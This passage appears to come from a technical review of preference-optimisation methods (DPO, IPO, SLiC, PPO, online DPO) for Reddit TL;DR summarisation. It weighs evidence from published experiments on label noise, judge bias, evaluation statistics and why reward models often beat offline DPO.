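The first part is a hinge, which falls linearly until the log-probability of the preferred summary is δ higher than that of the other, and then stays at zero. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so the preferred summary has to become 2.7 times as probable as the other. The hinge compares the policy's own probabilities, without a reference model, so it pushes the policy to reverse a wrong ordering however strong that ordering was at the start. The second part, weighted by λ, keeps the policy near the SFT model by continuing to train it on example summaries or on the best of its own summaries.

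The three losses treat disagreement differently. The table gives the point at which each is lowest, leaving out SLiC's second term.

| Loss | One label, for A | 80% of many labels for A | 55% of many labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (margin βh) | No limit | 1.39 | 0.20 |
| IPO (margin βh) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| SLiC hinge (gap in log-probability) | δ or more | δ | δ |

DPO distinguishes degrees of preference most finely when each pair of summaries has many labels, and overfits most when each pair has only one. SLiC's hinge loss sets the same target margin for a narrow majority as for a large one.

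In human comparisons on TL;DR, a 770-million-parameter model trained with SLiC beat OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO policy 66% of the time. Its summaries were somewhat longer, and the two models were about equal once Zhao and colleagues controlled for length.

### An experiment with flipped labels

In July 2026, Qu, Li and Yuan tested DPO in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* after swapping the preferred and rejected summaries in a random 20%, 30% or 40% of the public TL;DR training pairs. For a pair on which 80% of readers prefer A, these swaps reduce the expected share of labels for A to 68%, 62% and 56%, and the margin that matches those labels from 1.39 to 0.75, 0.49 and 0.24. The better summary is still expected to get most of the labels, but a model that fits each label closely learns many preferences backwards.

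Their correction, PACMR-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight between 0 and 1. A small network computes the weight from the difference and the sum of the two summaries' implicit rewards. To train this network without clean labels, Qu and colleagues reworded posts by translating them into Chinese and back into English. This should not change which summary is better, so they adjusted the weights to make the policy's confident preferences hold for the reworded post. With 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for intact pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. With 40% flipped, the averages were much closer, at 0.56 and 0.41.

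All methods trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, for one pass over the same damaged data. GPT-5.1 then compared the resulting models' summaries of 800 test posts with those from plain DPO. It judged each pair in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. Plain DPO was the baseline in every comparison, so it has no separate win rate, but its share of wins can be calculated from the published scores.

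| Labels flipped | PACMR-DPO wins | Plain DPO wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61.6% | 14.0% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 61.1% | 8.5% | 30.4% |
| 40% | 61.1% | 11.6% | 27.3% |

This is a large advantage for a method that uses no extra human labels. A much simpler method achieved most of this advantage at the lower noise rates. It uses σ(m) as the weight, so that pairs count for less when the policy's ranking contradicts their label, and it won 55.0%, 61.5% and 49.4% of comparisons with plain DPO. Noise may still have harmed PACMR-DPO despite its near-constant win rate, because the model it was compared with trained on equally noisy labels and may also have got worse.

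Despite its theoretical protection against noisy labels, IPO won only 10% to 12.5% of comparisons, while plain DPO won 52%, 41% and 24% as the noise increased. Qu and colleagues gave IPO the same training settings as DPO, including β and the learning rate, although the two losses respond to them differently. Better settings might have helped, but the result is a reason not to switch to IPO without tuning it.

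Random flips are also easier to correct than real disagreement, because they affect obvious pairs as often as close ones, whereas people disagree mostly about close ones. Real errors can be systematic. If labellers favour longer summaries, or treat copied sentences as a sign of accuracy, they will make the same errors, and a consistency check will not expose them. A method that gives less weight to labels that are unlikely under the policy may even discard the honest preferences of a minority. The experiment is good evidence about accidental errors, such as swapped columns or careless clicks, but weak evidence about differences in taste.

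### Pairs that another model wrote

DPO assumes that the reference model wrote the preference pairs. Even the original TL;DR experiment departed slightly from this assumption, because Rafailov and colleagues used OpenAI's comparisons, whose summaries came from a different but similarly trained SFT model.

The mismatch between the labelled summaries and the model's own can be much larger when a developer reuses old pairs to save on labelling. Suppose the old summaries mostly copy sentences from the post, while the new model paraphrases. The labels show which copied sentences people prefer, but not which paraphrases distort the post. Training then adjusts the probabilities of summaries that the new model would rarely write, and its own summaries improve only if what it learns from copied sentences generalises to paraphrases.

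Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, compare the loss on fixed pairs with the loss on pairs from the current policy. They find that the two differ by a term that is zero only if the policy matches the model that wrote the pairs, and conclude that fixed pairs move DPO's target away from the optimal policy. That conclusion is too general, because with unlimited labels on every possible summary and a policy able to fit all the true preferences, both losses are lowest at the same policy. The origin of the pairs matters because no real model fits the preferences perfectly, and training mostly reduces errors on the kinds of summary that are common in the data.

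Zhao and colleagues ran into this problem on TL;DR. When they trained their model directly on OpenAI's comparisons of other models' summaries, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. Training converged when the model wrote eight summaries of each post itself and a ranking model, trained on the same human labels, ranked them. According to the ranking model, the direct version beat the human-written summaries 83% of the time at its best checkpoint, and the version trained on its own summaries did so 86% of the time. That difference is small, and the ranking model may have favoured the second version because it had supplied that version's training labels, so the more stable training is the clearer benefit.

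The usual remedy is to fine-tune the model on the preferred summaries before DPO begins. This step is already part of the DPO procedure and needs no new labels. It makes summaries in the dataset's style, including many of the rejected ones, more probable under both the policy and the reference model, so DPO starts from texts the model might plausibly write. Rafailov and colleagues used it in their dialogue experiment, where an unknown model had written the pairs.

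Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries prepares the model for DPO but does not replace it. In Rafailov and colleagues' TL;DR experiment, this step alone brought no significant improvement over the SFT model. If a weak model wrote the old pairs, training on even its preferred summaries could make a stronger model worse, and the money may be better spent on collecting a smaller number of new pairs.

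### Summaries that no pair covers

The DPO loss depends only on summaries that appear in the data. Azar and colleagues illustrate this problem with three possible outputs, A, B and C, of which labellers compare only A and B. If the reference model writes all three equally often, 80% of readers prefer A to B, and β is 0.5, then the loss is lowest when A is 16 times as probable as B, regardless of C's probability.

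| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| One policy with the lowest DPO loss | 62.7% | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Another policy with the same loss | 16% | 1% | 83% |

C could be an excellent summary or nonsense. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the related point that DPO and IPO control the ratio between the probabilities of two summaries, but not how far each probability moves from the reference model. PPO can also misjudge C, because its reward model can only estimate the score. But PPO applies the KL penalty to the summaries the policy generates, so it directly penalises a shift towards C.

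No dataset can cover every possible summary, so DPO relies on training on one text to also change the probability of similar texts. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that in an idealised model, where each output has its own parameter, a training step leaves outputs outside the data unchanged. When they trained a language model on a single pair, a text with a similar meaning to the preferred one also became more probable. This spillover lets DPO improve summaries that nobody has labelled, but doesn't guarantee improvement on kinds of summary that are absent from the pairs.

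The quality of the sampled summaries matters as well as their variety. Kim and colleagues show, in a simplified model of training, that including good outputs more often strengthens the training signal. Su and colleagues find that DPO should converge faster on pairs with a large difference in quality, if the policy's own probabilities also differ widely in the same direction. Their result concerns an upper bound, so it does not guarantee faster training in practice, but it suggests that paying someone to choose between two nearly identical summaries is often poor value.

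The effect of the pool is explicit in IPO. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses a formula from Azar and colleagues to separate the influence of the sampled outputs from that of the reference model. IPO in effect scores a summary by its average win rate against the pool. If the pool consists mostly of poor summaries, a mediocre summary might win 95% of the time and an excellent one 99%. With β at 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of generating the excellent summary rather than the mediocre one by only 1.5. Against a stronger pool, the win rates might be 40% and 60%, and the factor would be 7.4. DPO works with log-odds and can in principle distinguish 95% from 99%, but it would need a great many labels to do so reliably.

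Kim and colleagues therefore recommend adding better outputs to the pairs and updating both the pairs and the reference model over several rounds. New pairs are closer to what the policy now generates, but each round needs new labels.

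## The first summarisation results and how far they can be trusted

In its first test on summaries, in 2023, DPO did slightly better than PPO even though conditions were far from ideal. Later experiments found either no real difference or a clear lead for PPO. The results probably differ in part because the PPO policy in the 2023 test was weak.

### The 2023 experiment

Rafailov and colleagues trained both methods from the same public SFT version of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Each policy then summarised Reddit posts from the test set, and GPT-4 compared each summary with the one the poster had written. GPT-4 received the two in random order and had to explain its preference in a sentence before stating its choice.

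At a sampling temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the posters' about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57% of the time. At a temperature of 1, a model picks tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. PPO's win rate fell sharply as the temperature rose, at worst to the level of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's fell much less. This difference matters more to someone who wants several different summaries of each post, for example to label as new pairs, than to someone who wants one summary at temperature 0.

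DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of Best of N, in which the SFT model writes N summaries of a post and the reward model picks one. Rafailov and colleagues tried up to 128 summaries per post, and the gains levelled off between 64 and 128. Best of N doesn't use reinforcement learning, so a badly run PPO can't explain DPO's lead over it, but a poor reward model could, because Best of N and PPO both rely on the reward model.

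They then tested the two policies on news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, without further training. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference highlights 36% of the time at temperature 0 and 31% at temperature 0.25, compared with 26% and 23% for PPO's. DPO's lead was larger than on Reddit posts, even though PPO had trained on extra unlabelled posts. But both policies did badly in absolute terms. OpenAI's labellers had preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference highlights, so copying the opening might have worked better than either policy.

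### What 272 judgements can settle

To check GPT-4's verdicts, Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to compare DPO's summaries at a temperature of 0.25 with PPO's at 0. They assigned two people to each of 150 pairs of summaries. One volunteer didn't respond and a few judgements were ties, which left 272 judgements. DPO won 58% of them.

If all 272 judgements were independent, the standard error would be

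√(0.58 × 0.42 / 272) = 0.030,

and the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 64%. But most pairs received two judgements, and these are related. The two raters agreed 65% of the time, whereas two people who each picked DPO at random 58% of the time would agree only 51% of the time. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, which makes the 272 judgements worth about 215 independent ones. The interval then widens to between 51% and 65%. So people probably did prefer this DPO policy to this PPO policy, but the true margin could be anywhere from negligible to large.

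The small number of raters is a further weakness. Each volunteer made 25 judgements, which implies that only 11 people compared DPO with PPO. They were students, recent graduates or visitors at Stanford, mostly in computer science. If one of the 11 had picked DPO 80% of the time instead of 58%, the overall result would have risen by two points. The interval also leaves out random variation between training runs, which can be large for PPO.

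The gap between the 61% and 57% win rates judged by GPT-4 is also small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two policies have those win rates against the same references, the stronger should beat the other about 54% of the time. DPO won 54% of the direct comparisons, so GPT-4's figures are at least consistent. A four-point gap between two win rates exceeds its 95% margin of error only with roughly 1,200 or more test posts, and later TL;DR studies used between 256 and 1,000.

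### How much depends on the judge

In GPT-4's judgments, DPO's win rate against PPO was 54% when the prompt included concision as a criterion. With a simpler prompt, it was 47%, which put PPO ahead. The study used both prompts in three comparisons, each against PPO at temperature 0.

| Opponent of PPO at temperature 0 | Human judgements | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 with concision prompt | Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt |
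|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 54% | 47% |
| SFT model, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 199 | 17% | 12% | 13% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 judges which summary better covers the most important points of the post. The other prompt adds that the summary should leave out unimportant details, and that a good summary is "both precise and concise". Rafailov and colleagues added this because GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did when given the simple prompt. PPO's summaries were probably the longer ones here, as they are in two of the three examples in the paper.

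The volunteers had answered the simple question, which did not mention concision. Rafailov and colleagues chose the concision prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to the human ones. That is a sensible way to calibrate a judge, but they chose the prompt after seeing how their own method fared under each. The human judgements are therefore better evidence for DPO's lead than the 61% and 57% win rates.

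GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgements on DPO and PPO about as often as people agreed with each other. The agreement rate was 67% with the concision prompt and 70% with the simple one, compared with 65% between people. Yet GPT-4 picked the wrong overall winner with the simple prompt, despite the higher agreement. This can happen because the agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge's errors favour one side. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 disagreed with 30 out of every 100 human judgements. In about 20 of those cases the person had chosen DPO and GPT-4 chose PPO, and in about 10 it was the other way round. With the concision prompt, the 33 disagreements split much more evenly, at about 18 to 15.

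Agreement also depends on how different the summaries are. When people compared PPO summaries generated at temperature 1 with ones generated at temperature 0, they agreed with one another 87% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with them about as often. A judge that does well on such easy pairs may still be unreliable when both summaries are good.

Some of GPT-4's explanations were wrong. For one post about high-fibre pasta, it praised DPO's summary for not assuming that the writer needed to lose weight, though the post came from r/loseit, a forum about losing weight. In the paper's dialogue experiment, GPT-4 compared two replies to someone who had asked for 7 plus 2. It preferred the answer 11, which it called accurate, to a rambling reply that included the right answer. Newer judges make fewer such mistakes, but even an accurate judge can prefer different summaries than the intended readers would.

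Differences between judges also make papers hard to compare. *β-DPO* (2024), which proposes adjusting β during training, judged TL;DR summaries with the simple prompt, so its win rates probably favour longer summaries more than Rafailov and colleagues' main results do. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) compared the same policies with the SFT model using two judges, GPT-4 and an open reward model built on DeBERTa, a smaller language model.

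| Base model | Algorithm | Win rate, DeBERTa reward model | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | PPO | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | ReMax | 62.7% | 71.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | PPO | 63.6% | 68.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | ReMax | 69.6% | 67.9% |

ReMax is a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm than PPO. The two judges disagree about which algorithm is better on both base models. One of the leads that reversed was six points, larger than DPO's four-point lead over PPO in 2023.

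Judges tend to agree more when the differences are larger. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compared GPT-4 with PairRM, a cheaper model built to choose between two answers. Both judged an SFT model at three temperatures and a DPO policy at five, each against 256 human-written summaries. They gave similar win rates and mostly the same ranking, which supports using PairRM for routine experiments. This doesn't show that either judge agrees with people, because both could favour longer summaries.

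### How strong the PPO baseline was

The 2023 PPO policy's 57% win rate looks weak next to OpenAI's earlier results, which were about 70% at a similar size and 61% with only 1.3 billion parameters. The judges were different, so the shortfall isn't certain. But GPT-4 rated this PPO policy more favourably than people did in all three of the study's comparisons, so harsh judging is unlikely to explain the gap.

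A PPO policy can be weak because the reinforcement learning went badly or because the reward model was poor. Rafailov and colleagues describe in some detail how they trained their reward model for film reviews, but say little about the one for TL;DR. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* that PPO is sensitive to errors in the reward model, whereas DPO is sensitive to a mismatch between the reference model and the source of the preference pairs. There was a slight mismatch of this kind here.

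Rafailov and colleagues suggest that their results may understate what DPO can do, because they barely tuned β. They set it to 0.5, while later TL;DR experiments used 0.1 or even 0.05.

The 2023 result is therefore better evidence of how the two methods perform with little tuning than of how either performs at its best. Still, a small team with a few weeks and no reinforcement learning experience may well get a better summariser from DPO than from a PPO run it can't debug.

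### An open reproduction of PPO

PPO does much better when it is trained with more care. Huang and colleagues trained PPO policies from three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with four random seeds per size and the same learning rate throughout. They used GPT-3.5 to compare the policies' summaries with the human-written ones.

| Pythia size | Reward model's agreement with human labels | Reward model's agreement with GPT-3.5 | PPO results, judged by GPT-3.5 |
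|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 63% | About 40% | Two of four runs below 20% |
| 2.8B | 67% | 73% | Better than OpenAI's released 1.3B policy |
| 6.9B | 69% | 77% | Best run won nearly 80% |

The two failed runs at the smallest size are a clear case of overoptimisation. They achieved higher values of the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, than the other runs, but produced summaries without spaces between the words, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". They differed from the runs that worked only in the random seed, so a comparison that trains PPO once could get either a failed run or a working one.

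The 80% is not directly comparable with Rafailov and colleagues' 57%, so the difference doesn't show that PPO improved by 23 points. Huang and colleagues used a different base model, took posts from the validation set instead of the test set, and used GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of GPT-4. They also changed the prompt, keeping the request to leave out unimportant details but replacing the sentence about concision with an instruction to judge accuracy, coverage and coherence. The instruction to judge coverage probably makes the judge penalise long summaries less.

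Length explains part of PPO's advantage over the SFT model. PPO's summaries were generally longer and its win rate rose with length, but it still beat the SFT model at any given length. The choice of judge may also have helped PPO. The 6.9B reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 more often than with the human labels it was trained on, so a policy trained to score well on that reward model might be rated more highly by GPT-3.5 than by people.

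Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models, on the same pairs as the reward models and in the same order. They measured how often DPO's implicit reward was higher for the summary that labellers had preferred, but didn't report win rates. The implicit reward matched the labellers' preferences less often than a separate reward model did, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. They suggest several possible reasons. A reward model can change its score through one new layer, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to do the same. The reward model's loss also applies only at the end of the summary, whereas DPO's involves every token, and only DPO's loss includes β.

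This test may have been unfair to DPO. Huang and colleagues copied its settings from the reward model, including a learning rate three times Rafailov and colleagues' default, and took β from PPO. That β was 0.05, a tenth of the value in the 2023 TL;DR experiment. Huang and colleagues were reproducing PPO, so they had little reason to perfect DPO, just as DPO's inventors may have had little reason to perfect PPO for the 2023 comparison.

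### DPO and PPO in the same setup

Studies that used DPO and PPO as baselines for other algorithms give a fairer comparison. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that PPO is needlessly complicated for language models and that older, simpler algorithms work better. *REBEL* (2024) proposes an algorithm that uses regression to fit the differences between reward scores. Both trained Pythia models on TL;DR and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones, on 1,000 and 600 test posts respectively.

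The last column of the table gives the share of direct comparisons that DPO would win against PPO, calculated from the two win rates under the Bradley-Terry model. This estimate is rough, but it puts studies with different base models on one scale.

| Study | Base model | Judge | DPO | PPO | Implied share for DPO against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-J, 6B | GPT-4 | 61% | 57% | 54% |
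| *Back to Basics* | Pythia, 6.9B | GPT-4 | 66.6% | 67.6% | 49% |
| *REBEL* | Pythia, 1.4B | GPT-4 | 42.7% | 51.7% | 41% |
| *REBEL* | Pythia, 2.8B | GPT-4 | 53.7% | 67.4% | 36% |

Only the two PPO leads in *REBEL* are clearly larger than sampling error in the table. They are averages over three training runs, and the standard deviation between runs was below two points. The table omits *REBEL*'s figures for a 6.9B model, 68.4% for DPO and 77.6% for PPO, because the PPO figure comes from Huang and colleagues' paper, which used a different judge.

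The near-tie in *Back to Basics* probably understates how well PPO can do. The paper's best algorithm, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), samples several summaries of each post and compares each one's score with the average of the others. Starting from the same SFT model and using the same reward model, it reached 77.9%, ten points above PPO, so the reward model could evidently support a much better policy than PPO found. PPO's results were also odd in the paper's dialogue experiments, where the Llama-7B model trained with it wrote replies averaging only 16 tokens and won 32% of comparisons, compared with 62% for DPO.

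DPO's results look steadier than PPO's. At 6.9 billion parameters, two separate teams using DPO got win rates of 66.6% and 68.4% with GPT-4 as the judge. Two results are not many, but they fit the general experience that DPO is easier to reproduce, while PPO's results depend more on the skill of the people using it.

In *REBEL*'s 2.8B experiment, the DPO and PPO policies had almost the same average reward-model score, 2.40 and 2.37, but PPO's win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 14 points higher. The DPO policy had moved more than twice as far from the SFT model, with a KL divergence of 64 compared with 27. DPO's high score may therefore be a sign of overoptimisation. A larger β might have kept the policy closer to the SFT model and narrowed the gap in win rate. At 1.4B, the two policies had moved equally far, and PPO's reward-model score was much higher.

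The labels cost the same in all these comparisons because each study used OpenAI's existing human judgements. That dataset is far larger than most hospitals could afford to collect. None of the studies repeated the comparison with only a few thousand pairs, so PPO's lead may not carry over to a small dataset. A reward model trained on so few labels would be less accurate, and PPO would then use a lot of computation optimising for its errors.

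More recent TL;DR experiments often compare DPO with methods other than PPO. *HAEPO* (2025) reports human ratings for two small models. DPO scored 3.5 and 3.7, while Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm without a value model, scored 3.9 and 4.0. The standard deviations were as high as 1.2, so GRPO's lead is weak evidence that it is better. The DPO pairs also matched a human-written summary with a model-written one, and no one judged which was better.

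Other studies compare PPO with modified versions of DPO. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO with online DPO, which learns from pairs that the policy writes during training. One large reward model both relabelled the TL;DR pairs and assessed the final summaries, to avoid a mismatch between labels and judge. PPO did best when every update used summaries from the current policy. Online DPO was much more robust than PPO when the summaries came from an older version of the policy. Using older summaries allowed generation and training to run at the same time on separate processors.

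Those results don't apply to ordinary offline DPO. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), with GPT-5 mini as the judge, online DPO clearly outperformed DPO on a fixed set of pairs. The offline version stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass over the data.

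## Why a reward model trained on the same labels often gives better summaries

PPO and online DPO use a reward model to score new summaries, and this usually leads to better summaries than offline DPO, even when the reward model is trained on the same human labels. The improvement is surprising because no person reads the new summaries, so the scores contain no new human judgement. The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that a reward model can lose information from the labels but cannot add any.

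Shi and colleagues' proof that DPO and RLHF reach equally good policies assumes unlimited labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods reach the same policy with any number of labels and any choice of pairs. This proof assumes that reward models and policies can express exactly the same scores, that the policy can represent the ideal solution, and that training finds it. The first assumption looks reasonable, since a reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with one new layer, but experiments still find a gap between the two methods.

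### One loss, two sources of pairs

Comparisons of DPO with PPO change the loss, the optimiser and the data all at once. To isolate the data, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, and expected DPO to behave similarly. They worked at Google DeepMind with T5 models, in four steps:

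1. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" model learned from the human labels and then relabelled every pair. From then on it stood in for people.
2. For offline training, a policy with 770 million parameters learned directly from the relabelled pairs.
3. For online training, a preference model of the same size learned from those pairs. The policy then wrote two summaries at each step, and the preference model picked the winner.
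4. The golden model compared each policy's output with that of a fixed, strong policy on 2,048 prompts.

With both online and offline training, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the SFT model (measured by KL divergence) and overoptimised. On OpenAI's summarisation data, online training generally had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak was clearly higher. The same happened on three dialogue datasets, though on two of them the peaks were closer together.

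The offline runs included a search over three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths. The online runs used a single configuration, which earlier work had tuned extensively on this summarisation task. The simulated judge is a more serious limitation. Unlike people, the golden model gives consistent labels. It also belongs to the same family as the preference model used for online training, so both may miss some of the same flaws that a human reader would notice.

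### Explanations that the ablations ruled out

Online training uses far more varied summaries than a fixed dataset contains. To test whether this variety explains the gap, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, about 128,000, and used them as a fixed dataset. Offline training on these pairs in their original order is mathematically the same as the online run, but training on them in random order did little better than training on the original dataset. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, so the pairs only need to come from a policy close to the current one.

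Training on better summaries did not close the gap either. When the finished online policy wrote both summaries in every pair, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model, even though the golden model supplied the labels. Pairs worked better when the SFT model had written at least one of the summaries. A large difference in quality between the two summaries didn't help on its own. These results qualify Kim and colleagues' advice to add better outputs to the data, because a model may learn little from strong summaries that are too different from what it would write.

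The preference model was also a better classifier than the policies. It predicted the golden model's choices on the training pairs with 70% to 90% accuracy, depending on the dataset, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. But among the offline policies, accuracy had almost no relation to output quality, and online policies wrote better text even though they ranked the original pairs no better than chance. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor way to choose the best DPO summariser.

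Tang and colleagues then replaced IPO with ordinary supervised training on the winner of each pair. The gap remained on two of the three datasets, including summarisation. It narrowed slowly as the policy grew to 11 billion parameters, but did not close. They concluded that sampling from the current policy is essential, but did not establish how it helps when a model trained on the old pairs labels the new samples.

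### DPO with and without a reward model

Swamy and colleagues tested the question directly on TL;DR, with DPO as the optimiser throughout. They used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and about 92,900 human-labelled pairs. Offline DPO made one pass over these pairs. Online DPO used them only to train a reward model, and then built its own pairs:

1. Train a reward model, starting from the SFT model, in one pass over the human-labelled pairs.
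2. Sample 25 summaries of each post from the SFT model, at a temperature of 0.1.
3. Rank the 25 summaries with the reward model, and make a new pair from the best and the worst.
4. Train the SFT model on the new pairs with DPO, using the same β, learning rate, batch size and number of steps as offline DPO.

The sampling happens once, before DPO training begins, so this is a much less demanding form of online training than Tang and colleagues'. GPT-4o judged the resulting summaries on 600 test posts, and the experiments used three random seeds.

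Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as Swamy and colleagues reduced the number of human-labelled pairs. With 600 test posts, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two win rates is between five and six points for a single run, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Neither a weak baseline nor extra training explains the gap. Swamy and colleagues spent a lot of time tuning offline DPO and got much higher scores than Rafailov and colleagues or *REBEL* had reported. They then had the finished offline DPO policy write new summaries and trained it on pairs that the reward model had picked. This helped more than a second pass over the human-labelled pairs with the same total number of training steps. Training on the new pairs also raised the value of the training objective, which does not depend on GPT-4o's judgments.

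Online DPO learned from the best and worst of 25 summaries, while most of the human-labelled pairs were not selected this way. The contrast between the best and worst summaries may have helped, although contrast alone had little effect in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

Swamy and colleagues also tested whether online DPO benefits from unlabelled posts, which offline DPO cannot use. Adding the posts from the SFT dataset nearly tripled the training set but barely changed the win rate. On TL;DR, online DPO's advantage seems to come from new summaries of the same posts.

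### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that learning to judge summaries well is simpler than learning to write them well. Many problems in computer science are easier to check than to solve, such as a Sudoku, which can take an hour to solve but only a moment to check. Judging a summary means checking whether the finished text covers the main point and invents nothing, whereas writing one means choosing each word before the rest exists.

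The mathematics of the optimal policy makes this difference precise. Set β to 1 and suppose that the reference model considers all summaries equally likely. If s is the part of the summary written so far and a is a possible next token, the optimal policy chooses a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

Q(s, a) = log Σ exp(r(x, y)),

and the sum runs over every summary y that begins with s followed by a. Each token's probability therefore depends on the rewards of all the summaries that could still follow.

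Suppose ten possible summaries of a post begin with "My" and 100 begin with "I". One of the ten has a reward of 3, and all the others have a reward of 0. A reward model only has to recognise the one good summary. The optimal policy has to start with "My" 23% of the time, up from 9% without the reward, and then produce the good summary in 69% of those cases. DPO must learn these word-by-word probabilities directly from the labelled pairs, while RLHF learns the reward from the pairs and then uses computation to work out the probabilities.

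In theory, every reward corresponds to a policy, so DPO has no more policies to choose from than a reward model has rewards. To explain why DPO needs more labels, Swamy and colleagues therefore add a second assumption, that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. Under this assumption, a reward model tends towards a simple rule that fits the labels, and reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that are best for such a rule. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the labels but aren't best for any simple rule.

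Comparing reward models of different sizes gives some support for this idea. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did not do visibly better. Judging a TL;DR summary therefore doesn't seem to require all the capacity of the model that writes it.

Separate reward models also predicted human choices on unseen pairs better than DPO's implicit reward did, as Huang and colleagues had found. Swamy and colleagues separated two causes of this gap. Accuracy fell when the score had to be a sum of token log-probabilities, and fell again when it also had to be relative to a reference model. The types of reward model ranked in the same order when each was used to pick the best of many new summaries.

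### Two tests in which the gap vanished

If the explanation is right, the advantage of online DPO should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks. For each, they trained a policy with offline DPO and then checked whether a round of online DPO improved it further, as it had with ordinary summaries.

The first task was to summarise a post in two words, which requires hardly any planning ahead. No human labels existed, so GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training summaries. It also judged the results on 6,000 posts. The online round added about one point at most, which is within the margin of error.

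The second task measured quality with ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order as in a reference summary. A model would need the reference to judge a summary this way, and a model that had it could simply write it out. The online round did not improve the score. A second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy could still improve.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve on another, and that experiment changed the source of the labels as well as the length. In the ROUGE-L test, a new post doesn't show which words its reference summary uses, so the reward model was probably inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model wouldn't help under almost any theory. A stronger test would keep ordinary summaries and human labels and vary only how hard the summaries are to judge.

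Another of the paper's experiments fits the hypothesis less well. The SFT model wrote two summaries of each post, GPT-4o chose between them, and these pairs replaced the human-labelled ones. Online DPO from the SFT model then only matched offline DPO. If judging is easier to learn than writing, online DPO should have beaten offline DPO here too. Part of the original gap may therefore exist because other models wrote the summaries in OpenAI's dataset, whereas the Pythia model itself wrote those in the online pairs. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since another online round that started from the offline DPO policy still improved the summaries.

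### A rival explanation: wording

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes the idea that DPO's implicit reward is less accurate because the same model must also learn to write. The researchers trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, even though the policy behind the implicit reward produced no correct routes.

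Their proof explains how this is possible. A policy can score correct answers higher than wrong ones by a margin of δ without making any correct answer more than exp(δ/β) times as probable as before. With a margin of 1 and β at 0.5, that factor is 7.4. An answer that had a one-in-a-billion chance would then have at most a 7.4-in-a-billion chance, yet its implicit reward would be high.

Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. A separate reward model scores a text from an internal representation of the whole, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward is a sum over individual tokens. Raising the probability of one word in a given position takes probability away from its synonyms, so a good summary in different words can lose reward.

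Razin and colleagues demonstrated the effect with models trained to prefer answers agreeing with a statement over answers disagreeing with it. Separate reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were reworded, the separate reward models were still 100% accurate, but the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell to about 2%. This is an extreme case, because the training set contained only four answers of each kind. In more realistic tests on general chat data, with six models of up to eight billion parameters, separate reward models also did better on paraphrased and translated answers. They had no such advantage when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code.

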